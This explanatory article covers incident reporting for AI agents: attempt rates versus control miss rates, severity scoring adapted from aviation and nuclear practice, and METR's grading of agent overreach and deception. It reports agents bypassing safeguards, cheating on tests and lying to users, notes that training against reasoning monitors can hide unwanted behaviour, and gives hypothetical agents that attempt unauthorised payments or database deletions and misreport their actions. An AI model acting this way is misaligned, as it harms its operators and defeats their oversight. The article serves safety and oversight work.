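# Incident reporting for AI agents: severity, attribution, and the difference between a working control and a model fix

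## What an incident report on an AI agent records

An organisation writes an incident report after an AI agent it runs has caused harm or tried to do something nobody authorised. The report records what happened, how serious it was, what caused it, what limited the harm, and what the organisation will change. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have similar reporting systems for accidents and near misses, and investigators use the records to find causes and patterns. The practice is still new in AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks that regulators and independent groups have published so far. It found disagreement over what counts as an incident and what a report should contain, and no settled view of what the reports are for.

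### Agents and controls

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as by running code, sending messages, changing files or buying things. In most current agents, the model is a language model, and ordinary software called scaffolding feeds it inputs and turns its outputs into tool calls. Tools increase the harm a model can do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable, whereas a chatbot could at worst have given the user bad advice.

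Developers shape what an agent tends to do with system prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer supplies with every use of the agent. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the model's internal parameters. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the parameters, but it does so by scoring the model's answers or actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. These methods change how likely an action is, but none of them makes an action impossible. Ezell and colleagues list a tendency not to follow instructions among the known weaknesses of agents.

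An attempt is any action by an agent outside what its operator authorised, whether or not it succeeds. A control is a safeguard outside the model that prevents, detects or limits an attempt. For example, a wholesaler might let an agent prepare payments to suppliers. A rule in the payment software that refuses any account missing from an approved list is a preventive control. A monitor that scans the agent's activity log and alerts a member of staff detects attempts, but it helps only if somebody responds in time. A daily ceiling on the total the agent can pay out limits the damage. A line in the system prompt telling the agent to pay only approved suppliers may be sensible, but it is not a control in this sense, because it works only through the model's own behaviour.

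### What counts as an incident

Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders a £40,000 payment to an account that doesn't belong to any supplier, and a bank employee finds the order odd and holds it. Nobody loses any money. Whether this was an "AI incident" depends on whose definition you use.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, defines incidents broadly. It collects publicly documented allegations and does not rule on each factual claim. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. To judge whether the system played a part, they consider whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have produced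 harm and an outside factor that prevented it. The wholesaler's payment fits this definition and resembles one of the guide's own examples, in which a bank employee steps in just before the victim of a voice-cloning scam transfers money.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The held payment is therefore a hazard and not an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes more than 18 months of deliberation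 among experts and officials over this distinction. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* lets each jurisdiction decide how much of either category to address.

If the wholesaler's own payment rule had refused the order before it reached the bank, the event would usually stay out of the database. Atherton and McGregor say that for an event to count as near harm, the factor that prevented the harm must be independent of the system and should not simply be a built-in safeguard that worked as designed. For example, a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count. The guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include tools, operators and workflows, so the payment rule most naturally belongs to the system, even if it is separate from the model.

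| What happens to the payment | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| It goes through and the money is lost | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee holds it | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The wholesaler's own rule refuses it | Usually not an incident | Arguably a hazard |

The last row matters most for judging whether a control works, but public databases are least likely to include that kind of event. An organisation that wants to learn from blocked actions needs a wider definition for its own records. Under that definition, an incident is an event worth reporting in which an agent caused harm or attempted to, and a near miss is an incident that caused no harm but could have. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count both harm events and near misses, but note that no consensus definition had emerged by July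 2025. Statutes define their own categories, which are generally narrower, and attach deadlines to them.

### Correction and corrective action

Quality management, the discipline of making products and processes meet their requirements, has long distinguished two kinds of response to a failure. Its standard vocabulary is ISO 9000, from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2015 edition defines a correction as an "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity", where a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It defines a corrective action as an "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". FDA's *MDSAP QMS Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure* (2024), written for a programme in which medical-device regulators share a single audit, reproduces this wording. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026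 and modified some definitions. A glossary from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, adds that a correction can accompany a corrective action and that a nonconformity can have more than one cause.

In the wholesaler's case, cancelling the payment order and suspending the agent's run are corrections. They deal with this payment but don't remove whatever made the agent order it.

Sometimes a correction is enough. The FDA procedure gives the example of a person who makes a mistake copying information into a database, which is often a one-time oversight that needs no further action. Calling an agent's odd payment a one-off requires evidence, because the agent will start its next run with the same parameters and system prompt, and many copies of it may be running at once. Under the procedure, if nobody can determine the cause of a failure, the person in charge must open a corrective action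 rather than settle for a correction, but should not carry out any corrective action until the cause is known, so the file stays open.

Corrective actions for agents take two forms. A control repair changes a control so that it misses fewer attempts. For example, the wholesaler might extend the payment rule to a type of transfer it did not cover. A model fix changes the agent's instructions, its training or the choice of model so that the agent makes fewer attempts. Both need a closure criterion, the evidence that the organisation requires before it marks the action as done. The FDA procedure similarly requires a method for judging effectiveness, with acceptance criteria, to be listed before the work starts. Since its January 2024 revision, the procedure has assigned the final check to a management representative or another designated person instead of the person who carried out the action.

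### From the initial report to the final one

Investigators rarely know the cause of an event on the day they discover it, and reporters who must name one immediately will guess. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose reporting in three stages: initial, follow-up and final. The initial report includes only what a reporter can reasonably supply: the system involved, how people were using it, the type and approximate amount of harm, and the suspected causes. The reporter marks dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body assigns the report an identification number, which later versions cite, and each submission is automatically timestamped so that readers can see how the account changed over time.

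The wholesaler's initial report might record in a few lines that the agent ordered a payment to an unapproved account, that the payment rule blocked it, and that no loss is known and the cause is unknown. A follow-up adds the model version, the activity log, and perhaps two earlier orders of the same kind that nobody had noticed. The final report gives the established cause, an assessment of the controls, and the corrective actions with the evidence for closing them.

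Frameworks differ in when they require detail about causes. The European Commission's template initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving root causes to the final report. The OECD's framework and one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology require detailed causal categories from the start. Sidhu and colleagues see a drawback to lighter requirements too, because open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

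The word "report" can confuse newcomers because the AI Incident Database uses it for any source document about an event, such as a news article or a court filing. One incident can have several reports.

### The parts of the report

The first part describes the event. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter records observable behaviour and avoids causal explanations at this point. This is useful because "the agent ignored its instructions" is already a theory. The event part also identifies the model and its version, the tools connected to it and how much autonomy it had. It gives the dates when the event started, was detected and ended. The Commission's template does not define the end date, so one reporter may enter the day the harm stopped and another the day engineers repaired the system. This part also states who or what detected the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis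 of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases.

Severity comes early in the report because it determines who must respond and how fast. A blocked action needs two ratings, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could credibly have occurred if the controls had failed. For the refused payment, the actual harm is close to nothing, and the potential harm may be £40,000 or more.

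The third part explains why the agent made the attempt and what in its training, instructions, tools or surroundings contributed. The fourth records the impact, meaning who or what the event affected, how, and how badly. The Commission's form focuses on users, while the OECD's also covers groups such as children, trade unions and businesses. If the £40,000 had gone astray, an unpaid supplier might well have suffered without ever using the agent.

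The fifth part, control performance, lists the controls that the attempt encountered and those it should have encountered, and states what each one did. The sixth lists the corrective actions, each with an owner, a date and a closure criterion. Existing forms cover these two parts least. The form that Sidhu and colleagues offer for initial and follow-up reports has a box for known limitations, safeguards or mitigations, where a reporter can record that a payment rule existed. It has no field for whether the rule worked or for what will change. The AI Incident Database records responses, but its definition of a response covers investigating, containing, correcting, compensating, regulating and litigating, so a cancelled payment and a retrained model can end up in the same category.

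### Who reads it

Incident responders read the earliest version of the report, often while the agent is still running, to find out what to stop. The model's developer, often a different company from the one that deployed the agent, needs the model version and the logs to reproduce the behaviour. Risk managers use the report to judge how much risk remains under the current controls and fixes. Auditors look for the evidence behind each action marked as done. Regulators check whether the event meets a legal threshold and whether other companies have reported similar events. The people affected want to know what happened to them and what the organisation has done about it. Insurers can also use incident information to estimate risks for their policies, according to Wei and Heim.

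These readers cannot all have the same document, because the most useful evidence about a cause may be the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it acts) or its browser history, and either can contain private or commercially sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing incident databases usually lack such evidence for this reason. They distinguish what a report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request.

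## Why a working control and a model fix are separate findings

When the payment rule refuses the agent's £40,000 order, the wholesaler learns that the rule stopped one payment, but not how often the agent will order such payments next month. If nobody changes the model, its instructions or its environment, the sensible guess is that it will order them as often as before. The fact that the control blocked the action is therefore not evidence that the agent will attempt it less often.

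### The arithmetic

Over a given period, an organisation should expect this much harm from one kind of attempt:

expected harmful actions = runs × attempt rate × miss rate

A run is one use of the agent on a task. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent makes a given kind of attempt, and the miss rate is the share of those attempts that the control fails to stop. A model fix is meant to lower the attempt rate, and a control repair the miss rate.

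Suppose the wholesaler runs its agent 100,000 times a month. The agent orders a payment to an unapproved account in 1 run in 10,000, and the payment rule misses 5 per cent of those orders because it doesn't cover every type of transfer. On average, that makes 10 attempts a month and one harmful payment every two months.

| Situation | Attempts a month | Miss rate | Harmful payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
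| Starting point | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Control repair cuts the miss rate tenfold | 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Model fix cuts the attempt rate tenfold | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Same model fix, but the wholesaler removes the control | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Same model fix, but the control misses half of the remaining attempts | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The control repair and the model fix reduce the harm equally, so on this measure alone the wholesaler could pick whichever is cheaper. But if the wholesaler gives the same agent a new job where no payment rule applies, the model fix may still help, while the control repair won't.

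Chemical engineers use the same kind of multiplication in layer of protection analysis. Himakuntala's *Creating a LOPA Project Report* describes how the analyst estimates the frequency of a harmful outcome from the frequency of an initiating event and the probability that each independent protection layer fails. *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide by the consultancy Primatech, also expresses a layer's strength as a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by its probability of failure. A layer with a 5 per cent miss rate therefore has a factor of 20. The guide notes that analysts work with orders of magnitude. Nobody should expect estimates for an AI agent to be more precise.

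*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for scoring the risk of AI agents. The formula multiplies the frequency of a threat by factors such as its severity, then divides by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is the probability of catastrophe under a baseline policy divided by the probability with the controls in place. In a simulation of a warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data, this ratio was about 1.5, and the robot still had a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds. A control can therefore reduce risk meaningfully and still leave most of it. The paper's overall risk scores have no monetary or physical unit, so they are useful only for comparison.

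### Closing the incident because the block worked

In the example, the agent keeps making 10 attempts a month after the rule refuses a payment, and the rule keeps missing one in twenty of them. A reviewer who sees the refusal may still conclude that the system worked and close the file.

A single block is weak evidence even about the rule. A rule that misses half of all attempts still stops the other half, so a rule that stops nearly every attempt is only about twice as likely to produce that block. Estimating the miss rate takes many attempts, usually staged ones.

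Medicine has a well-documented precedent. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six people in the 1980s, according to Leveson in *Medical Devices*. An older model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors. When an operator edited a prescription in certain ways, the software could set the machine up wrongly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. This had happened since the centre acquired the machine. Independent protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

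Frank Borger, a physicist at the centre, traced the blown fuses to the software only after he heard about the overdoses on the Therac-25. That machine relied largely on software for protection, and the same error had caused fatal overdoses in two patients at a Texas hospital.

In the formula's terms, the Therac-20 had frequent attempts and a miss rate close to zero. The same software was lethal in a machine without those circuits. A company takes a similar risk if it closes its incidents because the payment rule blocked the attempts, then moves the agent to a workflow without such a rule. The comparison is limited because a programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but a language model's tendency to make an attempt has no single line to correct. A record of blocked attempts may be the organisation's clearest early warning about an agent.

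### Relaxing the control because the model changed

The opposite error is to drop a working control after a model fix. The developer retrains the model, attempts fall from 10 a month to 1, and the wholesaler drops the payment rule because it sometimes delays legitimate payments. Expected harm doubles to one bad payment a month, even though the model fix worked as the developer promised.

Removing a control with a 5 per cent miss rate multiplies the harm from a given number of attempts by 20, so the wholesaler would suffer less harm only if the model fix cut attempts more than twentyfold. If the control stays but gets worse, a model fix that cuts attempts tenfold reduces harm only while the new miss rate is below 50 per cent, ten times the old one.

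A month without a harmful payment is weak evidence that the fix worked. At the starting rates, about three months in five would pass without one anyway, assuming that attempts occur independently. Estimating the attempt rate takes many runs before and after the fix.

Sometimes people stop looking for problems even though nobody has formally removed the control. In September 1985, the Therac-25's manufacturer, AECL, modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. AECL claimed its analysis showed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a hundred-thousandfold. A few months later, a patient there developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment. The hospital's medical physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned, given such an improvement. They recorded the cause as unknown, and about a year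 later the machine overdosed a second patient.

The Yakima case is an imperfect example because AECL modified hardware as well as software. The company had also told the hospital that it knew of no similar injuries, which gave the staff another reason to look for a different cause. Still, the staff's readiness to suspect the machine was one of the few remaining ways to detect an overdose, and AECL's claim about a fix made them less ready to do so.

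AECL eventually did both kinds of work. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes an outside consultant who inspected the software and recommended changes, and a final report that also called for 10 hardware changes. The plan AECL announced in February 1987 included a circuit that would halt the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner note that this circuit protected against software errors as well as hardware failures, so it was useful even if some bugs had not been found.

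### How the rates affect each other

The formula is correct for any month in which the wholesaler knows both rates. The mistake is to measure the miss rate before a model fix and assume it still applies afterwards.

The miss rate can change even if nobody touches the control. Suppose nine of the wholesaler's ten monthly attempts are ordinary bank transfers, which the rule always refuses, and the tenth is a refund, which the rule catches half the time. The overall miss rate is 5 per cent. Now suppose the developer retrains the model on examples of the ordinary transfers, since those fill the logs, and the agent stops making them. Only the refund remains, so the miss rate rises to 50 per cent, although refunds are no harder to catch than before. The expected harm is still 0.5 missed attempts a month, because the fix removed only attempts that the rule already refused.

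Training can also change how visible an attempt is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reviews research which found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can leave the unwanted behaviour in place but make it harder for the monitor to detect.

Human reviewers, like anyone searching for something, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10 per cent to 30–40 per cent or more when researchers changed only how often targets appeared. This happens mainly because people want more evidence before they report a target, not because they become less able to see one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which reducing the share of bags with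 a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent raised the miss rate fourfold.

If the wholesaler used a human approver with a 5 per cent miss rate, and a tenfold model fix had the same fourfold effect, the miss rate would rise to 20 per cent. Expected harm would fall to 0.2 payments a month, instead of the 0.05 expected if the miss rate had stayed the same. That is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the tenfold fix alone would suggest.

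It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to people who review an agent's actions. Most of them involve looking for objects in images, and attempts in the wholesaler's example were already far rarer than the targets in the laboratory. An automated filter may also pass only suspicious orders to the reviewer, who then sees attempts much more often than 1 in 10,000. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which the effect appeared only when participants learned whether their answers were right, and many reviewers of agents rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

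Retries can raise the chance that an agent gets past a control. If an agent tries three times in one run, and the control has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14 per cent. Retrying does not help against a fixed rule that refuses the same order every time. Where an agent can retry, the organisation should measure the control's failure rate per run, counting a run as a failure if any try gets through.

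Two monitors that each miss 5 per cent of attempts would together miss only 0.25 per cent if their errors were unrelated. If both use the same language model, they may well miss the same attempts. Primatech allows the probabilities to be multiplied only if the controls are independent, and Karim and colleagues say that analysts must model overlapping controls jointly.

### Is a system prompt a control?

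Some developers use one word for all of these measures. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of strengthening its "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards", and it has elsewhere listed system prompts among its guardrails. According to a survey of company policies by Sidhu and colleagues, Google's possible safeguards include monitoring, account moderation, and safety post-training, which is further training to make a model behave safely. If training counts as a safeguard, then improving a model's training improves a safeguard, and the difference between repairing a control and fixing a model can seem to be only a difference in wording.

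In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers not to use the system prompt as a security control. It says training can be effective but cannot guarantee how a model will behave. Critical checks, such as whether a user has permission to do something, should run outside the model in a deterministic way that an auditor can inspect.

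This is good advice about what to rely on, but a company could follow it and still call its system prompt a safeguard. Classifying a measure by the rate it changes is more useful for an incident report. By that test, the wholesaler's instruction to pay only approved suppliers is a model fix, whatever the company calls it, because it doesn't change the share of any given type of order that the payment rule refuses.

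The classification also prevents double counting. Karim and colleagues have a similar rule for their formula. Anything that makes an attack more likely or its consequences worse goes in the numerator, and anything that makes an attack harder or recovery faster counts towards control effectiveness. If that instruction cut attempts tenfold and the wholesaler entered it both as a lower attempt rate and as a stronger control, it would claim a hundredfold reduction in harm from a tenfold drop in attempts.

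Classing measures by the rate they change doesn't always work, because that rate doesn't always indicate whether a measure is inside or outside the model. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes training models so that their written reasoning carries more information about their outputs, and reports that monitors generally became more accurate as this information increased. Such training changes the model, but its purpose is to lower the monitor's miss rate. Ezell and colleagues discuss blocking an agent's access to websites that contain malicious text, which can hijack the agent's goals. This block is outside the model but lowers the attempt rate.

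Other measures, such as the daily ceiling on payments, change neither rate, because the formula counts harmful actions regardless of their size. The classification of some measures depends on what the organisation counts as an attempt. Suppose a second model reviews each planned payment before the agent places the order. This review reduces attempts if the company counts orders, but reduces misses if it counts plans.

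For these cases, besides a label, the report should give the place where the change was made, the rate the organisation expects it to affect, and the point at which an action counts as an attempt. The organisation should measure both rates, because a change aimed at one may have affected the other.

### When one action is enough

Some incidents need only a control repair, and others need only a model fix. Suppose an agent keeps trying to open a folder that it has no permission to read, and tests confirm that the permission system blocks every attempt. The expected harm is close to zero at any plausible attempt rate, and retraining the model could cost more than it is worth. A company that rents its model from a developer may not be able to retrain it. Leveson and Turner give a more general reason to put controls first, which is that nearly all complex software will misbehave under some conditions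 and there will always be another bug. An organisation that tried to train away every unwanted tendency before closing an incident might never close one.

In other cases the control needs no change. If the agent ordered the £40,000 payment because the supplier list in its system prompt was outdated, and the payment rule refused the order as designed, the wholesaler should correct the list. Changing a rule that has no known gap would cost money and might introduce a new fault.

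The report needs a finding on each rate, even if only one leads to an action. The entry for the folder might record that the attempt rate is unchanged and that the organisation accepts this because the permission system refuses every request. Anyone who later proposes loosening those permissions can then look up how many attempts they were blocking.

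## Rating severity when the action was blocked

A blocked action does no harm, but somebody still has to decide how urgently to respond to it. Suppose the wholesaler runs a second agent to maintain its computer systems, and this agent tries to delete the production database, which holds every customer's orders, but the database software blocks the command. If the wholesaler rates severity only by harm done, this event scores zero, the same as an agent trying to open a folder it had no permission to read.

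Rating events only by the harm they might have done scores almost every attempt too high, because people can usually imagine a way for it to end in disaster. For example, the folder might have contained a password, which the agent might have used to log in to the database. If every attempt scores high, responders can't use the score to decide which one to deal with first.

Recording both actual and potential severity keeps the blocked deletion from being overlooked, but it doesn't distinguish a close call from a remote possibility. To do that, the report also has to state which barriers remained between the event and the harm. A barrier is anything that could have prevented the harm, including a control, an alert member of staff or luck.

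Aviation and the nuclear industry have scored events this way for years, but AI has no equivalent yet. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification that AI companies use to sort incidents when they detect them. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which mature high-risk industries do as a formal part of detection.

### How aviation scores a flight that landed safely

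Most airline safety reports concern flights on which nobody was hurt. In the late 2000s, a working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed Event Risk Classification, a method for ranking these reports. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, explains the method in its guidance *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024).

The assessor asks what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. ICAO points out that the most credible outcome is subtly different from the worst one, which assessors typically use in a traditional risk matrix. A traditional matrix also requires a guess at how likely the event is, but here the event has already happened, so the assessor judges the barriers instead.

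The two answers lead to one of 13 boxes, each with a value:

| Most credible accident outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row counts as a single box. The values rise steeply, and an airline may change them, along with the green, yellow and red bands that indicate how tolerable the risk is. An event that could have destroyed an aircraft scores 50 if effective barriers remained, while one that could only have caused minor injuries scores 100 if no effective barrier remained. The matrix avoids both defects of a single severity rating, because a possible catastrophe never scores zero and doesn't automatically go to the top of the list.

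European Union law now contains a more detailed scheme built on similar questions, which leaves the assessor less room for judgement. *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, reproduces the legal text. The assessor first picks the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, such as a collision in the air or an aircraft leaving the runway. The size of the aircraft and its closeness to populated areas determine how many people could have died. A table converts these answers into a letter, from E for an accident with injuries but no deaths up to X for one that could have killed more than 100 people. A separate letter, A, means no accident was likely.

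The assessor then works through eight barriers, listed in the order in which they would normally act:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| Planning before the flight or other operation | 2 |
| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| Human awareness of the situation, and action on it | 2 |
| Warning systems, and action on them | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
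| Protections, including luck | 1 |
| Low energy of the event (for certain accident types only) | 1 |

One of these barriers stopped the event. The barriers listed before it count as zero because they didn't prevent the escalation. The assessor adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of the later barriers that remained. A table converts this sum, which can reach 18, into a score from 0 to 9, where a low score means that little protection was left.

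Suppose two large airliners are on course to collide and a cockpit warning prompts one crew to climb. The warning system stopped the event (weight 3), and the assessor judges that late recovery and protections remained (1 each). The sum is 5, which gives a barrier score of 3 and an overall rating of X3, in the yellow band. If the warning had failed and a pilot had swerved at the last moment, the sum would be 2 and the rating X1, in the red band. Nobody is hurt in either case, but the scheme's numerical equivalent is 1,000 for X3 and 100,000 for X1.

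Assessors must also mark whether they know or merely assume that a barrier remained. This is useful, but both labels add the same weight to the total, so a reader who sees only "X3" can't tell how much of the score depends on assumptions.

### The nuclear scale's rule for events without consequences

Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public quickly how significant an event was. Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and a single death from radiation Level 4.

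Most reported events are failures of equipment or procedures with no actual consequences, and rating by harm alone would put all of them at Level 0. INES therefore has separate criteria for what its manual calls degradation of defence in depth, meaning that some of the safeguards between a hazard and people failed while others held.

For a facility such as a research reactor, the rater starts with the maximum potential consequences, meaning what would have happened if every safety provision had failed. The rater then groups the provisions that still worked into independent safety layers, counts the layers, and uses the count and the maximum consequences to look up a basic rating in a table. The rater may raise this rating by one level if a common cause disabled several provisions at once, procedures were inadequate, or the safety culture was poor, because a count of layers can miss these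 problems.

For an operating power reactor, the basic rating also depends on whether anything challenged the safeguards. If nothing did, the rater considers how likely a challenge was. The same distinction is useful for AI agents. Engineers might find a gap in a permission rule during a review, before any agent has attempted an action the gap would have allowed. That finding deserves a rating too, but it is not evidence that the agent attempts such actions.

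INES rates an event without actual consequences no higher than Level 3, and allows Level 3 only if the failure of every safeguard could have caused an accident at Level 5 or above. The maximum is lower for activities with less potential for harm, such as transporting small medical sources.

The ceiling on INES means that a near miss always ranks below a death from radiation. That is a value judgement, and the European aviation scheme makes a different one. It gives 100,000 points to the airliners that missed each other only because a pilot swerved, and 10,000 to an accident that killed one person. This makes sense for a regulator deciding where to direct safety work, but it would be a strange way to tell the public, or a bereaved family, how serious an event was. An organisation that runs agents has both kinds of reader, so it should publish the actual and potential ratings separately.

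### How METR grades what an agent did

Neither industry has to consider whether the equipment concealed what it was doing. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from the most capable AI models, has built a grading scheme around this question. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It contained 44 incidents in June 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* still gave the same count after the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

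METR scores each incident on two axes, overreach and deception, which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, for example by bypassing a safeguard or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user or choosing an approach because it was less likely to attract attention.

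Each axis has four tiers, which correspond to the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest tier, the agent stays within the task's bounds. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

After METR sorts the incidents into tiers, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 places each one within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from the Opus 4.7 system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests, so the model grades some of its own conduct. However, it cannot move an incident to a different tier.

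Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

These counts are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own capability tests, and METR chose them because they looked interesting in a quick review. The same tests produced more than 100 solutions METR judged to be cheating. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, so a company that publishes more about its agents appears more often. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Public accounts often had too little detail to grade confidently, and METR says it can't rule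 out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never noticed.

The lack of a worse incident in the catalogue is weak evidence that none took place. METR collected the catalogue for a wider assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and participants could redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR also acknowledges that its wish to keep good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged.

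METR's grades measure overreach and deception, not harm. An agent that cheats on a programming test and hides it may score high on both without harming anyone. An agent that deletes a live database because it mistakes it for a test copy could ruin the business, but it wouldn't qualify for the catalogue because it didn't knowingly overreach. The grades are most useful for judging the remaining barriers. If an agent lied about what it had done, a control that relies on the agent's own summary deserves little weight.

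### Three versions of one deletion

In each of the following versions, the wholesaler's agent issues a command to delete the production database. The potential severity is the same in all of them because the deletion could permanently destroy every customer's current orders. This rating assumes that the backup and the earlier controls all fail. Otherwise the backup would count twice, once in lowering the potential severity and again as a remaining barrier.

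| Version | Actual severity | Potential severity | What prevented permanent loss | What remained behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permission rule refuses the order | None | Permanent loss of live orders | The rule, working as designed | A backup that staff have tested |
| The order fails because a credential has expired | None | Permanent loss of live orders | Chance | A backup that nobody has tested |
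| The deletion goes through and staff restore the data | Three hours without the database | Permanent loss of live orders | The backup | Nothing known |

When the permission rule refused the order, two barriers were in place, and the wholesaler has evidence for both. The report should record the event because the attempt is evidence about the agent, but it doesn't require an overnight response.

The expired credential is much more worrying. This credential, the digital key the agent's account uses to log in to the database, had an expiry date for reasons unrelated to deletions. The order would have gone through a week earlier, or after somebody routinely renewed the key. The European aviation scheme counts luck as a protection, with a weight of 1 out of 18. After luck, the next protection was a backup that might or might not have worked. An incident report that records only "access denied"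 would make this event look identical to the one the permission rule stopped.

When staff restore the data after three hours, the actual severity is the highest of all, and the wholesaler owes its customers an explanation. It should not reduce the rating to zero just because the data was restored. Similarly, INES rates large releases by the amount of radioactive material that escaped, not the doses people received, because a well-run evacuation can keep doses small after a very serious accident. The report should state what the agent deleted, how long the outage lasted, and whether any orders placed since the last backup are missing.

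If the wholesaler ranked these events by harm done, the restored deletion would come first and the other two would tie at zero. If it ranked them by how close it came to losing its data for good, the expired credential would arguably come first, because the restored deletion showed that the backup works, while the expired credential left the backup untested.

The table would look the same whatever the agent believed it was doing. If the agent knew the database was live and later told staff it had only examined some old files, its scores for overreach and deception would rise, even though the harm and the backup were unchanged. The wholesaler would then also have reason to check the agent's earlier reports.

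### When raters disagree

Two competent people can rate the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems because its founders expected reasonable people to disagree. A database can store conflicting ratings, but a company that must quickly decide whether to suspend an agent needs one rating, or at least a rule for choosing between two.

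In the expired credential case, the two raters' scores could differ by a factor of about 25. Suppose both put the permanent loss of live orders in the top row of the ARMS matrix. One trusts the untested backup enough to call the remaining barriers limited, which gives a score of 102. The other gives the backup no credit and arrives at 2,500. These numbers are only an illustration, because ICAO says the method was not designed for use outside aviation. The raters disagree only about whether the backup works, which they could settle by trying to restore it onto a spare machine.

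A report should include both the severity rating and its inputs: the outcome the rater had in mind, the barriers they counted, and whether the evidence for each barrier is known or assumed. If two raters differ, the report can give both scores and identify the input they disagree on. Until someone has checked that input, the higher score is the safer guide to how fast to respond.

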